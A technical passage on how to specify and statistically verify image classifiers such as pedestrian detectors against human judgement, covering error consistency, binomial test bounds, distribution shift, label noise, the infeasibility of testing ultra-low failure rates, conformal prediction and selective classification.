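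Good agreement on ordinary pictures also doesn't ensure that a classifier ignores the same changes as people do. The warm-up for the bird-or-bicycle contest gives a striking example. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 100% on the ordinary pictures and so agreed perfectly with the unanimous judges there. Under one of the pixel attacks its score fell to 1.6%. (Both scores allow the network to abstain on a fifth of the pictures.)

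People and networks also respond differently to larger changes. Wolff and colleagues use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's match the shape, compared with 60% for a large version of CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions. The change of texture therefore affects CLIP's answers more often than people's. Other experiments measure how much of a given change people tolerate, and engineers can turn the results into requirements.

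### Error consistency

Agreement image by image is harder to interpret than it looks, because two observers who are both usually right will agree on most pictures by chance. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a measure that they call error consistency. It only looks at whether each observer is right or wrong on each picture. If observer i is right with probability pᵢ and observer j with probability pⱼ, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

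c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Let c_obs be the share of pictures on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Error consistency is 1 if the two observers err on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

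For example, suppose a person and a classifier are each right on 90 of 100 pictures. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they are both right on 85 pictures and both wrong on 5, the observed agreement is 90%, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. An agreement of 90% is therefore less than halfway from chance to a perfect match. Shared mistakes give the same κ. By chance they would share one mistake, and at most they could share ten. They share five, so κ = (5 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.44.

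In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that κ can be read as a rate of copying when both observers are equally accurate. A κ of 0.44 would result if one observer copied the other's outcome, right or wrong, on 44% of the pictures and responded independently on the rest. When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1, and a classifier can get a low score only because it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

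Error consistency has two limitations as a measure of whether f matches O. If a person calls a cat a dog and the classifier calls it a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. The second, more basic limitation is that counting mistakes requires correct labels from some source other than the observers, such as the photograph behind a silhouette. If O supplied the correct labels, O would never be wrong, and κ would be zero for any classifier that made at least one mistake. Error consistency therefore measures whether a classifier makes mistakes on the same pictures as individual people do, which is useful to know but is not the ideal requirement.

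### How close current models come

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks with people on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Consistency between networks and people was near zero on the line drawings and the conflicting pictures. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were.

The gap has since narrowed. Wolff and colleagues report these averages over 17 sets of altered pictures:

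| Observer | Error consistency with people | Preference for shape over texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP on blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring the pictures, with no change to the network, closed more than half of CLIP's gap to people but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. This suggests that a good part of the gap came from the 200-millisecond viewing time, because CLIP's input contained detail that people had no time to take in. A filter that Wolff and colleagues optimised for the purpose reached 0.38, but they tuned and tested it on the same pictures, so it may do worse on new ones. On another set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of models.

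In the most recent comparison, which includes chatbots that accept pictures, Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the average person. The κ between two people was 0.489 on average. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49) matched this when compared with the ten people. Newer models are not reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their κ with people was only 0.33 and 0.39.

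The κ values for pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the values ran from 0.31 to 0.62, and most of the 45 models fall inside that range. Whether these models err "like people" therefore depends on whether the standard is the average person or the least typical one.

Success with silhouettes doesn't carry over to other tasks, either. In another test, people and models saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The best model, GPT-5.5, made the most common human choice in 56% of 500 cases. People who repeat the test make that choice about 86% of the time, and a model that always named the same position would score 39%.

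These numbers are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, and recommend using at least 1,000. When they re-examined an earlier ranking of 52 models, the gap between people and models held up, but many of the differences between models did not. The order of the four leading models on 80 silhouettes is therefore unreliable.

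Error consistency is especially fragile when people are nearly always right. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), two groups of people were right on about 96% and 95% of 550 trials, and the κ between the groups was only 0.163. By the formula, this corresponds to about five shared mistakes, compared with the one expected by chance. If people's few mistakes are mostly accidents, a classifier has hardly any human pattern to match.

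### Should a classifier copy human mistakes?

If O(x) is the most common answer people give after a glance at x, then the specification f(x) = O(x) requires the classifier to repeat the mistakes most people make at a glance. A classifier that correctly recognised an airplane where most people saw a knife would violate this specification.

Designers can't demand both high error consistency with people and high accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculate that no classifier could exceed an error consistency of 0.674 on their benchmark, and that a classifier would have to get about a third of the pictures wrong to reach it. As accuracy approaches 100%, error consistency has to approach zero. They think the conflict isn't only arithmetic, because a classifier that outperforms people must be using features that people don't use.

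It makes sense for a classifier to copy human mistakes when it stands in for a human viewer. Athreya and Malladi have in mind companies that are starting to let models check charts before people read them. If readers will confuse two colours in a chart, a model that easily tells them apart is a bad checker. Researchers who use networks to study human vision also want the networks to make human mistakes because, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, two systems that use the same strategy should fail on the same pictures.

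An emergency brake is different, because whether somebody is standing in the road is a fact, and people's answers matter only as evidence of it. Engineers should therefore construct O from the best evidence people can give, by asking several judges and giving them a sharp picture and as much time as they want. A driver who overlooks a pedestrian at a glance is mistaken by that standard, and the classifier does not have to repeat the mistake.

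It may even be better for the classifier's mistakes to differ from the driver's. If each misses 10% of pedestrians and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. With the error consistency of 0.44 from the worked example, that rises to 5%, which makes the driver a much poorer backup. The counterargument is that people can anticipate human-like mistakes more easily. Drivers expect trouble in fog, but not on a clear day with a pedestrian in plain view. That is a good reason to warn drivers about a system's odd failures, but it hardly justifies a fivefold increase in the pedestrians that both miss.

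On a dark road, a camera frame may show so little that even careful judges with unlimited time can't tell whether anyone is there. The requirement then allows the classifier to give any answer, even though a pedestrian may be in front of the car.

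## Bounding the rate of disagreement with people from a labelled sample

The ideal requirement, f(x) = O(x), forbids even one disagreement on an image that people can label. Engineers can replace it with a weaker requirement that a finite number of human labels can support. They pick a distribution D of labelable images, such as the frames that one model of car records on country roads in daylight, and require that the disagreement rate

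R = P(f(X) ≠ O(X)), with X drawn at random from D,

stay below some limit p. Computing R exactly would take the value of O on every image. But people can label a random sample, and the number of disagreements in it limits how large R can plausibly be. A successful test then gives a certificate that R is below p with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of a wrong certificate that the engineers accept, often 5%.

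### The exact bound

Suppose people label n images drawn independently from D, and the classifier disagrees with them on k. If the disagreement rate were e, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements would be

B(k, n, e) = Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. This probability falls as e rises. The upper bound U(k) is the largest e for which it is still at least δ. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It has uses well beyond classifiers: *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies the same formula to how often a system leaves the set of states predicted for it.

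The bound is wrong with probability less than δ. It is wrong only if R > U(k), which means that B(k, n, R) < δ. Let k* be the largest count with B(k*, n, R) < δ. The bound is then wrong only if the sample contains k* or fewer disagreements, which has probability B(k*, n, R) < δ.

With no disagreements at all, the sum has a single term, (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives

U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

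For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Disagreements | Images | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes about 6,900 error-free images instead of 3,000, but making the limit on the disagreement rate ten times lower takes ten times as many images.

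The targets for the emergency brake SMIRK are easy to test by this standard. Testing the 7% limit on missed pedestrians requires 42 independently chosen pedestrians without a miss, and testing the target for 99% of five-frame sequences requires 299 independent sequences without a violation.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test result this good would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

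### Why the test images must be new

The derivation assumes nothing about f except that the engineers fixed it without looking at the test images. The bound therefore holds equally for a network with 138 million weights and for one that always answers "no". It also holds for every distribution D. Because f must be fixed beforehand, *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), which credits the result to Langford, calls it a test bound, meaning that it can be used to evaluate a classifier but not to learn one.

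Suppose a team trains 1,000 classifiers, each with a true disagreement rate of 0.2%, and tests them all on the same 3,000 images. Each has a 0.25% chance of making no mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one classifier makes none is above 90%. The team would pick that one and report a bound of 0.1%, half the true rate.

The team could test the winner on new images, or it could divide δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05/1,000, the bound for a classifier with no disagreements on 3,000 images rises to 0.33%, which is valid and still useful. The second method requires counting every classifier that anyone compared on those images, including ones other teams tried years ago if the test set is public. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) cites a 2015 technique for reusing a test set without overfitting to it. It also warns that the results of cross-validation,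 which repeatedly splits the same data into training and test parts, varied more in its experiments than the binomial formula predicts.

### Rare cases disappear in an average

If one pedestrian image in 1,000 shows someone in a wheelchair, a classifier that recognises every pedestrian except wheelchair users would make about ten mistakes in a test on 10,000 pedestrian images. The resulting upper bound on its rate of disagreement with people would be about 0.17%. That bound would be correct, even though a car relying on the classifier would not brake for anyone in a wheelchair.

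Engineers can address this by computing a separate bound for each group. If there are K groups and each bound has an error probability of δ/K, all K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) applies this method to groups defined by the network's confidence. With ten groups, a 0.1% bound for each requires about 5,300 error-free images per group, or 53,000 in all. A random sample would need about 5.3 million pedestrian images to include 5,300 of wheelchair users, so engineers would have to seek those images out without favouring easy ones.

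Small groups are a practical problem even for companies with a lot of data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes charts comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers, but only for cities where it has driven enough miles. The method also cannot protect a group that nobody thought of, such as wheelchair users in the datasets that left them out.

Importance sampling is a related technique for estimating the overall rate when a few rare cases cause most of the failures. Engineers test more of the rare cases, then give each failure on them less weight. If wheelchair users make up half of the test images instead of one in 1,000, each mistake on them counts 0.001/0.5 = 1/500 as much as it would in an ordinary average. This saves a lot of labelling if engineers guess correctly where the failures are, but they also need to know how common the rare cases are. They need a different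 formula for the bound too, because the weighted mistakes no longer follow a binomial distribution.

### When the images in use differ from the test images

A bound applies to the distribution D it was computed on, and D is hard to specify. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft with cameras, observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't specify that domain well. Boundaries such as "daylight" or "below 70 km/h" also don't always match boundaries in the image data. In practice, the procedure for collecting test images determines D.

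Let D′ be the distribution of images in use and R′ the disagreement rate on it. The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of images. The images on which f and O disagree are one such set, so

R′ ≤ R + TV(D, D′).

If a test on country roads contained no snow and 2% of the frames in use are snowy, the distance is 2%. A bound of 0.1% then grows to about 2.1%, which the true rate can reach if the classifier fails on every snowy frame.

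This inequality is always true but often useless. Suppose that the cars in use have a new camera with one dead pixel, which is always black, and that this pixel was almost never black in the test images. The distance between the distributions is then close to 1, its maximum, so the inequality allows the classifier to be wrong every time, even though its real performance may not have changed.

Reweighting can give a much better answer. Each test image gets the weight w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), which is how many times as common it is in use as in the test, and the average of the weighted mistakes over all test images estimates R′. This needs three assumptions: people would label a given image the same way in both settings, every kind of image in use had some chance of appearing in the test, and the engineers know the weights. If the test excluded snowy images that appear in use, the second assumption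 fails and no weighting can correct the estimate.

Suppose instead that 20 of 10,000 test images were snowy and the classifier made no mistakes on the whole set. Without a shift, the bound would be 0.03%. From only 20 snowy images, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the classifier fails on at most 17% of snowy images. If snow makes up 2% of the images in use, the bound on the overall rate becomes about 0.37%, more than ten times as high.

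Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, raised the same difficulty for software in general. They noted that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to measure how demanding a site is. It is sometimes easier to defend the weaker claim that a system is no more likely to fail in a new situation than in the old one, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes methods for cases where the evidence suggests this.

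### Mistakes in the labels

The test compares the classifier f with the dataset's labels, some of which differ from O because of slips or careless judges. Whenever f disagrees with O, either f disagrees with the dataset's label or that label disagrees with O. If η is the share of wrong labels, the true disagreement rate is therefore at most the measured rate plus η and, by the same reasoning, at least the measured rate minus η.

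With η = 1%, a measured bound of 0.1% supports a true bound of only 1.1%. A perfect classifier would also appear to make about 30 mistakes on 3,000 images. Label errors are more dangerous when the classifier shares them. If the labellers wrongly marked people pushing bikes as "no pedestrian", and the classifier learned this from training labels by the same people, its mistakes on those images would count as correct answers.

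Checking only the images where the classifier and the labels disagree would never reveal such shared mistakes, so somebody has to recheck a random sample of all the images. If careful judges recheck 3,000 labels and find nothing wrong, η is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the true bound in the example becomes 0.2%. This bound holds at 90% confidence because either of the two statements it combines could be wrong.

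Bounding the disagreement rate at one in a million would require labels that are wrong on only about one image in a million. If each judge mislabels 1% of images, independently of the others, a majority of seven judges is wrong on about one image in three million. Labelling three million images this way would take 21 million judgements, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Independent errors are harder to get, because judges tend to mislabel the same dark or blurred pictures.

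### Attackers choose their images

The error rate measures how often a classifier makes mistakes on random images, but an attacker searches for images that cause mistakes. No test on ordinary pictures would have predicted how badly the standard network did under attack in the warm-up for the bird-or-bicycle contest.

Engineers can run a particular attack on a random sample of images and bound how often it succeeds. If it fails on all 3,000 images in a sample, it succeeds on at most 0.1% of such images, at 95% confidence. The binomial formula is valid because the attack and the classifier together act like one new classifier. The bound covers only that attack, and an attacker can read about the test and try something else. A guarantee against every attack has to cover every image that an attacker could make.

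### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation authorities often require failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. They report that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to establish a similar bound on software failures. If a system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure at that limit is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. At ten inputs a second, the limit is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input.

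They allow one exception, for a system that receives a single input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each one, which would need only 16 days of testing. Classifiers don't qualify, because although a computer can run through stored images much faster than a camera records them, somebody also has to label each image. A 95% bound of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ labelled images, which would take 34 million years to label at one second each.

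Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. In the testing of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew from 289 to 1,054 units while the total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

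Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not reduce the testing needed. If three versions of a program vote and each fails once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs, provided their failures are independent. But establishing independence, they say, requires testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

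The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

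Driverless cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles, the smaller of these distances. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, which are common enough to count. Kalra and Paddock asked what companies could show before selling rides to the public, so this record doesn't refute them. Their 275 million miles must also be free of deaths, and a bound of this kind assumes one unchanging system, whereas companies keep updating their software. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result doesn't carry over to other roads.

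### Asking less of each image

These calculations concern whole aircraft and cars. The error rate on a single image may not need to be nearly as low if the system looks at many images before it acts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a network's allowable miss rate from a safety target. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and the software may miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations (0.02%). The software examines twelve images and reports a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them. If the network misses 10% of images independently, the chance of seven or more misses out of twelve is about 0.005%, well within the target. The network could miss up to about 12.4% of images and still meet it.

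Pai then asks for 26,393 independent test images, enough to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Pai gets this number from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity but, as Pai acknowledges, is pessimistic. With the exact binomial bound, about 6,500 images would rule out a miss rate more than 1.2 points above a measured 10%.

The assumption that the twelve images are independent is weak, because they are consecutive frames of one video. If the network misses a faded sign in the first frame, it is likely to miss it in the next eleven as well. In the worst case, the network misses one sign in ten in every frame and never misses the others. Its miss rate per image is then the required 10%, but it overlooks the sign in 10% of taxi operations with one sign each, which is 500 times the target. Pai concedes that the frames are not independent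 and defends the assumption as a way to set requirements, not to verify them. This defence holds only if engineers also test the target for the whole operation directly, as Pai requires. That test takes about 15,000 independent taxi operations without an overlooked sign, which is a large number but not an impossible one.

### Starting from prior confidence

The bounds so far use only the test results. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to show how little a failure-free test proves by itself. An assessor who starts from a certain kind of complete ignorance and sees no failures in t hours should expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next t hours.

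An assessor with good reasons for confidence can conclude more, but few people could justify a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is at least

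θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the least favourable distribution, a good system has a disagreement rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p, where testing is least likely to expose it. To reach 95% confidence that the system is good, the sample size n must be about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, with a goal, ε, a hundred times lower. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's number. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε. The same formula works for images. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the disagreement rate is at most one in 100 million, about 755,000 images without an error, instead of three million, would support a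 limit of one in a million.

The formula also shows how much of the work the prior confidence does. At θ = 95%, the required number of miles is zero.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address a related problem by finding the lowest probability that the next m uses will all succeed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system practically never fails and has no opinion about how bad it might be otherwise. Before any tests, the guaranteed probability of success is 90%. After k successes, the probability that the next k uses will all succeed is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant assessor. The calculation assumes that uses are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Consecutive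 video frames are far from independent.

The 90% prior confidence is hard to justify for a classifier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety mechanisms that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. But we can't justify prior confidence in a pedestrian classifier by proving that it agrees with people, because nobody has a formal specification to prove that against.

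## Guarantees for single predictions: sets of labels and the option to abstain

A bound on the disagreement rate is one number for the whole classifier, the same for sharp and blurred pictures. Two methods let the output vary with the difficulty of the picture. In conformal prediction, the classifier returns a prediction set, a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability. In selective classification, it returns one label or abstains, and engineers bound the error rate among the pictures it labels. Both work with any trained network and need only some new pictures that people have labelled.

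### Building a prediction set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It starts from a network whose scores for the labels lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Engineers choose an error rate α, such as 10%, and then:

1. Pick a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits picture x badly. A simple choice is one minus the network's score for y.
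2. Collect n new labelled pictures, the calibration set, and compute s for each picture with its human label.
3. Sort these n numbers and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new picture x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so q is the 900th smallest score. If q = 0.8, the set contains every label to which the network gives at least 0.2. Suppose the network gives the thing in front of the car 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "shadow", 0.10 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "road sign". The set is then {pedestrian, shadow}.

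The proof uses exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pictures (999 for calibration and the new one) is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If there are no ties, the new picture's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The set contains the picture's human label exactly when this score is in one of the first 900 places, which has a probability of 90%. For other values of n and α, the probability is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

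This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network. If the scores were random noise, a classifier with 1,000 labels would return about 900 of them at random, and the guarantee would still hold. A good network makes the sets small. The calibration set has to be large enough for the chosen α. If α is one in a million and there are fewer than 999,999 calibration pictures, the rank exceeds n and the set has to contain every label.

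On ImageNet, current networks produce quite small sets. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) reports results for a target of 80%. With the simple score, a small network that labels 70% of the photographs correctly produces sets averaging 1.50 labels, and a large one with 89% accuracy produces sets averaging 0.85. The second average is below one because some sets are empty. The method can return empty sets and still meet the target because the large network is right more often than the target requires.

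Angelopoulos and Bates warn that sets built with the simple score tend to miss the right label too often on hard groups of pictures. An alternative adds up the network's scores from the most likely label down to y. With this method, the two networks' sets contain 5.93 and 2.00 labels on average.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% probability is an average in two respects. First, it averages over possible calibration sets. An unlucky calibration set gives a threshold that is too low, so fewer than 90% of future label sets contain the right label. With 1,000 calibration pictures, Angelopoulos and Bates put the true share typically between 88% and 92%. Engineers who want at least 90% from their own calibration set can set the threshold at a larger score. With 999 pictures, about the 915th smallest score achieves this for 95% of calibration sets.

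Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration pictures, but its basic form requires retraining the network for every candidate label of every new picture. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) applies it to networks trained on pictures and text, and finds that the variance of coverage is about 30% lower than with the split version. However, the proof of coverage doesn't extend to the fast solver the paper uses.

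The guarantee also averages over pictures. If 5% of a camera's pictures show a pedestrian, sets that always omit "pedestrian" can still contain the right label 95% of the time. The 90% describes only how often the procedure succeeds, so it doesn't apply to any particular set. When people agree on what a picture shows, the set {shadow} for that picture is either right or wrong.

### Why nobody can promise it for every picture

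Engineers would prefer the probability that the set contains the correct label to be at least 1 − α for each picture x separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this conditional coverage from the marginal coverage that conformal prediction provides. Its example is a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

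Vladimir Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that a guarantee for each object is usually impossible. Barber and colleagues restate the result for predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring.

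To see why, suppose that picture x is not in the calibration set. The calibration data would look the same whether people call x "pedestrian", "shadow" or anything else, so a method that has to work in all of these cases must include each label with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the set for x therefore contains at least 90% of all labels on average. Strictly, the theorem needs infinitely many possible inputs, and there are only finitely many digital pictures, but a car's camera practically never records the same one twice.

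Statisticians can avoid this by assuming that the distribution of labels changes smoothly with the input. For pictures, they would then have to define similarity in terms of pixels, which is close to the original specification problem.

Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. Engineers can meet it simply by lowering the overall error rate to αδ. If wheelchair users appear in one picture in 1,000 and α is 10%, the overall error rate has to be 0.01%. Even if all the misses fall on pictures of wheelchair users, they affect at most a tenth of those pictures. But the label sets become far larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better when the groups can be arbitrary.

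### Guarantees for groups and labels chosen in advance

If engineers define the groups beforehand, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each, such as one for day and one for night. The car must then assign each new picture to a group. A light sensor can distinguish day from night, but recognising a wheelchair user is itself a perceptual task.

Calibrating by label avoids this difficulty. The software compares each candidate label with a threshold computed only from calibration pictures with that label, so it doesn't need to know the right label in advance. The guarantee becomes

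P(y ∈ C(X) | O(X) = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y,

where C(X) is the prediction set. Wheelchair users can have a label of their own, provided that the network gives scores for it.

For the emergency brake SMIRK, which is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, engineers could take 999 pictures of such pedestrians and use the 930th smallest score as the threshold. The sets would then omit "pedestrian" for at most 7% of such pictures on average. However, "pedestrian" would also appear in more sets for pictures without a pedestrian, and the guarantee does not limit how often this happens.

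These guarantees no longer hold when the classifier is used on pictures that differ from those it was calibrated on. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three networks for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage fell only to about 86%. But coverage was below 70% for 10–12% of the labels, whereas chance alone would put essentially none that low, and it was zero for the worst label.

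Calibrating a separate threshold for each label on photographs raised the worst label's coverage on new photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but did not fix the failures on sketches. Raising the overall target to 99.9% did not solve the problem either. For CLIP, one of the three networks, the worst label's coverage then reached 31%, with sets averaging 453 labels.

Sharma and Dutta also looked for signs in the photographs that a label would fail on sketches, and found none that worked. CLIP's accuracy on photographs of an object was almost unrelated to the coverage on sketches of it (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.70 for its accuracy on sketches). Engineers could therefore find the failing labels only by having people label sketches. Even when thresholds were calibrated on sketches, coverage for the worst label rose to just 75%.

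### Choosing when to answer

Selective classification adds a threshold θ to the classifier f. The classifier answers if its confidence κ(x), for instance its highest score, is at least θ, and otherwise abstains, as classifiers could in the bird-or-bicycle contest. Engineers then want the error rate among the answered pictures,

P(f(X) ≠ O(X) | κ(X) ≥ θ),

to stay below a limit r, while the classifier answers as many pictures as possible.

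Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, sort m labelled pictures by confidence and run a binary search for the threshold θ. At each candidate they count the mistakes among the answered pictures and compute the exact binomial bound. They divide the allowed probability of a wrong bound by the number of candidates tried, which is 13 for 5,000 pictures. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this division by starting at the strictest threshold and lowering it until the bound would exceed r.

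With ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, Geifman and El-Yaniv obtained these results on ImageNet. Each limit holds with 99.9% confidence:

| Limit on the error rate | Measured error rate | Share of pictures answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |

Networks can abstain less often when the task is easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, a network with an error rate of 6.5% could guarantee a rate of 1% by abstaining on about a fifth of the pictures and labeling the rest. More accurate networks can also abstain less. The large ImageNet network with 89% accuracy has an error rate of about 11% without abstaining, whereas ResNet-50 had to abstain on a third of the pictures to reach 10%.

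Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this one holds with high confidence for the particular sample the engineers drew. But it is still an average over pictures, and the classifier can abstain more often on some kinds of picture than on others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) documents this difference between objects on usual and unusual backgrounds, in networks that connect pictures with text.

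Confidence also becomes less reliable when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers under several such shifts, including cancer detectors on images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew stronger, the classifiers fell further below the accuracy that an ideal ranking of the images would give, and they became "over-confidently wrong".

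### When people disagree about the label

Both methods assume that each calibration picture has one correct label. If a majority vote labels a picture "bird" even though 40% of people see a bicycle, the set {bird} counts as fully correct.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters in dermatology. The data covered 1,949 cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible skin conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible for each case. A condition received a weight of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, with ties sharing the weight. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the distribution of expert opinion.

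Stutz and colleagues first calibrated the sets in the usual way for 73% coverage, using only each case's top condition. The sets contained the top condition about as often as intended, but on average they covered only 62% of expert opinion.

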